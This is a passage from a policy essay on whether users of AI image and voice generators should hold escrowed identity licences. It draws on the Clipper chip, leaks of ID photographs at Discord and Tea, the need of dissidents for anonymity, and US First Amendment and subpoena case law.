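The United States argued over a similar compromise in the 1990s. In April 1993 the government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but allow investigators with legal authority to listen. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of it. An encrypted call began with a block of data that identified the chip and contained the call's key in encrypted form.

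In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the receiving chip checked this block with only a 16-bit checksum. A user could try random blocks until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average, and then make an encrypted call that investigators could not decrypt. Modern group signatures are much harder to cheat this way because they include a proof that the sealed tag is genuine.

The chip also had problems that better mathematics would not have fixed. Its use was voluntary, so criminals could choose other encryption, and foreign customers had little reason to buy phones that the American government could tap. Few people bought the phones, and the government had given up on the chip by 1996. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1998) argued in *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* that any such system would be less secure and more expensive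 than ordinary encryption, because it adds another route to the data that somebody has to guard.

Kilian and Petrank thought escrowing identities was easier to defend than escrowing encryption keys. Both people on a phone call lose by using key escrow, so both want to avoid it, whereas a service that admits anonymous users benefits from being able to have an offender named. The authority that reveals identities also cannot act until the service sends it a sealed record. Revealing an identity shows who made a picture that investigators already have, while a Clipper key exposed private conversations.

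That comparison is fair to the idea, but it assumes the AI service wants to take part. If a government made licences mandatory, the service would have to comply, and users who disliked the scheme could run an open-weight model instead, much as callers could choose phones without the chip.

### Leaked documents

People who object to identity checks often point to the risk that the documents will leak. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that hackers had accessed data held by a customer service contractor, and that about 70,000 users might have had photographs of their government IDs exposed. The contractor used the photographs to review appeals from users Discord had judged underage.

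Three months earlier, hackers had obtained about 13,000 selfies and ID photographs from Tea, an app where women share warnings about men they have dated. Tea had collected the pictures to confirm that new members were women, and said it had kept them to meet law enforcement requirements on cyberbullying. A licence register would keep its records for a similar reason.

A sealed credential would have helped Discord's users, since neither Discord nor its contractor would have needed their documents. Hackers who broke into an AI service would get sealed tags, and hackers who broke into the issuer would get a list of licence holders but no record of what they had made. This is an improvement on the registers that hackers broke into in South Korea. The issuer would still be a tempting target unless it deleted the document photographs after each check and kept only the name and tag.

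Keeping signatures only briefly also limits the damage from a leak but, like the six-month minimum in China's labelling rules, makes it harder to help victims who discover a picture late. A service could keep a signature longer when someone reported the picture, but that would not help a victim who had not yet heard of it.

### Satire, reporting and people without papers

Some people need to use these tools anonymously. *Welcome to Chechnya*, a 2020 documentary, digitally replaced the faces of gay and lesbian people who were fleeing persecution. In 2024, Venezuelan journalists used AI-generated presenters to read the news because the government was arresting reporters. Hiding such users' identities until a court orders them revealed would do little to protect them if the government they feared controlled the courts.

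The danger is smaller in a country with independent judges, but users cannot know who will appoint the judges in ten years. A future government could also add to the list of offences for which a court may reveal a user's identity, just as investigators found uses for printer dots beyond tracing forged banknotes. Someone who wants to make a video mocking a minister might therefore hold back, even though the law now protects satire. Nobody seems to have measured how much a sealed register discourages such people compared with an open one.

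Safeguards could reduce this risk. The law could narrowly list the offences that justify revealing an identity, require the opening bodies to publish how many identities they opened, and provide a lawyer to argue the user's side at the hearing. The bodies could notify the user after each opening, once this would no longer harm the investigation. Some group signature schemes also prevent the authority from unsealing signatures at will, because a second body must first release a separate key for each message.

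Complete anonymity can violate victims' rights. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), someone had placed a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy, and Finnish law did not let the police make the internet provider identify the person responsible. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that Finland had violated the boy's right to respect for his private life because it had left him without an effective way to have the offender identified and prosecuted. The ruling supports tracing people after a serious offence, but it does not establish that a country must collect everyone's identity in advance.

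A licence could also exclude people who cannot prove who they are. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. In rich countries, the group includes some homeless people, refugees and teenagers. An issuer could accept a statement from a school or social worker instead of a passport, but every alternative gives fraudsters another way to get a credential.

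### American law on anonymity and permits

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts governments, so an AI company can choose to demand ID from its customers. A law requiring ID would face a challenge, and a court would first have to decide how far using a generator counts as speech. Courts have protected some AI-generated work. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes after a lawsuit by Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad that imitated Kamala Harris's voice.

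Opponents of a licence would rely on *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and Ohio fined her $100 for leaving off her name. The Supreme Court ruled in her favour. It accepted that Ohio had an interest in preventing fraud and libel, but found that the state could pursue them directly without banning anonymous leaflets in general. Defenders of an escrowed licence would reply that the public would never see the user's name, whereas Ohio required the author's name on every leaflet.

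That reply is weaker against *Watchtower v. Stratton* (2002), which concerned a permit. The village of Stratton, Ohio, required people to register with the mayor's office before going door to door to promote a cause. The mayor issued the permits routinely and for free, but the Supreme Court struck down the rule 8–1, partly because canvassers had to give up their anonymity and could not speak on the spur of the moment. The Court also doubted that the rule would stop criminals, who could knock without a permit or register under a false name that nobody checked.

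An escrowed licence would differ from Stratton's permit because the issuer would check users' names without revealing them to the AI service. The Court also suggested that a rule limited to commercial activity and requests for money might have been easier to justify, so a licence only for advertisers who use cloned voices would be easier to defend than one for everybody. But a general licence would be broader than the permit, because users would need it even for pictures they never showed to anyone.

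Supporters of a licence would cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). Texas requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three under intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. It treated the burden on adults as incidental to the state's power to keep such material from children. The dissenting judges wanted strict scrutiny, under which a state must use the least restrictive means that works.

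Opponents would answer that Texas was allowed to keep minors from the material in question, while most generated pictures are lawful for everyone. An age check also needs only one fact about a visitor, and the Texas law forbids whoever runs the check from keeping identifying information, whereas escrow requires somebody to keep it.

Evidence about effectiveness would matter under either test. A court would probably ask how much misuse the licence could reach, since people can download open-weight models, and whether filters or consent checks would work as well with less effect on speech. It would also consider the issuer's discretion, because American courts have long distrusted officials who can, without clear criteria, refuse permission to speak.

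### Subpoenas that already unmask users

American victims can already try to identify an anonymous offender by suing an unnamed "John Doe" and asking for a subpoena that orders the company holding the offender's account details to hand them over. Many courts first apply some version of a test from *Dendrite v. Doe*, a 2001 New Jersey case. The person suing must try to notify the anonymous user, identify the offending statements and produce enough evidence to support each part of the claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the user's right to anonymity.

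A similar test would suit an opening authority. The victim of a sexual deepfake can usually produce the picture and swear that she did not consent. A politician who sues over an obvious parody may fail the test, in which case the satirist would stay anonymous.

Congress has considered a much lower standard. The NO FAKES bill would let people who object to a digital replica of themselves ask a court clerk for a subpoena to identify the uploader. Tuccille (2025), in *Heavy-Handed Legislation Targets AI-Generated Replicas of Voices and Images*, objects that companies would have to reveal names whenever somebody merely alleged a violation. EFF criticised a related bill, the No AI FRAUD Act, for covering parodies and political cartoons. If an opening authority had to act on such allegations, splitting its key among five bodies would give satirists little protection.

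Police can often identify a user more easily than private citizens can. For example, federal law lets them obtain the names and payment details of an email provider's customers with a subpoena that no judge has to approve. An escrow scheme that always required a judge's approval would protect users more. But if the AI service took card payments, police could ask for the cardholder's name instead, so the scheme would protect only users who could pay anonymously.
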